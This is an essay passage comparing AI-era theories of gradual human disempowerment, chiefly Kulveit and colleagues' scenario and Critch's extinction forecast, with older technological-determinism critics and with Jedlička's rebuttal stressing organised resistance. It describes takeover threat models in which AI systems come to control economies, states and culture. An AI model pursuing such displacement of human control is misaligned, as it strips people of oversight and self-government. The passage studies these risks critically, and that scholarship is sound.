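Recent writers make predictions that are somewhat easier to test. Kulveit and colleagues give no forecast of their own, but they quote one by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He assigns 40 of those 50 percentage points to the years from 2030 to 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This is a personal judgement, not the result of a model, but later events can contradict it, whereas nobody can say by what year Ellul's predictions should have come true.

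Kulveit and colleagues also propose measures of human influence, including AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the proportion of popular culture created by people. They suggest the complexity of legislation as a sign of how well people can understand the law, though tax codes became hard to understand long before AI. The other measures also need careful interpretation, because AI could produce a large share of output while people kept firm control of what it produced. Anthropic's 26 per cent has the same weakness. It measures how much research Claude leads, but knowing how often people overrule Claude, and what they would lose without it, would be more informative.

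### Resemblance and influence

Two theories can resemble each other without one having influenced the other. The main text of *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Dafoe's 2015 article on determinism and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, but not Ellul, Mumford, Heidegger, Marcuse, Galbraith, Winner or Hughes. Its account of the state relies on Tilly and on studies of rentier states. Its account of the economy draws on Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, and its account of culture draws on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how ideas spread and compete.

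The more direct predecessors worked on AI. In 2019 Paul Christiano suggested that machine learning would help people "get what we can measure" and so cause a slow catastrophe. Ellul had similarly complained that instruments could not measure much of the damage technique did to daily life. Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until none has any reason to protect people.

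Some of the older ideas may have reached AI researchers indirectly through Dafoe's article, which discusses Hughes and Winner, who drew heavily on Ellul. Otherwise, the citations suggest that AI researchers largely worked out the same mechanisms themselves. This is a little more reason to take the mechanisms seriously, since people with different training found them plausible. But the newer writers could also repeat mistakes that critics of the older theories had already pointed out.

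### Jedlička's criticism

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that they have done so. He takes his account of technological determinism from Winner and Dafoe. He applies it to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and to a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In his view, both describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance.

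His first complaint, that feedback in these scenarios only ever makes things worse, is not quite true of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes several kinds of feedback that restrain harm. For example, a government that mistreats its soldiers risks being overthrown, and people slowly learn to recognise dangers such as spam and online radicalisation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will weaken these restraints, but Jedlička is right that they say little about new restraints AI might create. If millions of people lost their jobs within a few years, they would have a strong reason to vote for the same policies, and politicians would have a strong reason to listen while elections still mattered.

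He also objects that the scenarios leave out organised resistance. His examples include the Luddites, the English farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He expects more resistance of this kind, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals who may be good at organising. *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, but mainly to explain why they would stop working. Unions would lose their bargaining power once employers had AI workers, and governments could use AI to predict and prevent unrest.

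Jedlička's own examples support both sides. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The screenwriters did better, winning limits on AI in their contract while the studios still could not make films without them. Kulveit and colleagues would predict this, since they argue that people have power as long as others need their work. But the screenwriters' success also shows that Kulveit and colleagues should have paid more attention to early resistance, which has the best chance of success.

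The third complaint is that the scenarios assume one path for every country. Jedlička contrasts the European Union, with its stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, with China's tight state control and the largely voluntary approach of the United States. Kulveit and colleagues do call the disempowerment they fear "global and permanent", but they also consider countries that give up some of the benefits of AI to keep people in control. They fear that the most powerful economies would then belong to the states whose people had the least influence, so they call for international coordination. This is Dafoe's argument from competition, and it allows countries to differ for a long time. Whether the differences last depends on how much a country loses by being cautious and whether its rivals can exploit the gap, but neither paper tries to measure this.

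The general charge of determinism is also only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene, so they are not determinists in Bimber's strict sense. They suggest compulsory human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They also admit that limits on AI would probably be stopgaps and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Jedlička explains that by determinism he partly means a way of building scenarios in which technology sets the course and society reacts. In that weaker sense he has a point, because Kulveit and colleagues leave nearly all their remedies to governments and researchers and say very little about what unions, parties or protest movements might achieve.

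Jedlička's alternative is the *social singularity*, a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI disrupt society so much that they change how AI develops. This could happen before advanced AI exists, and a warning could help prevent the outcome it describes. The idea is a useful correction to scenarios that ignore how people react to forecasts. But he does not specify when resistance would prevail, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's power comes from, a revolt that late would be much less likely to succeed, because those in charge would no longer need the people revolting.
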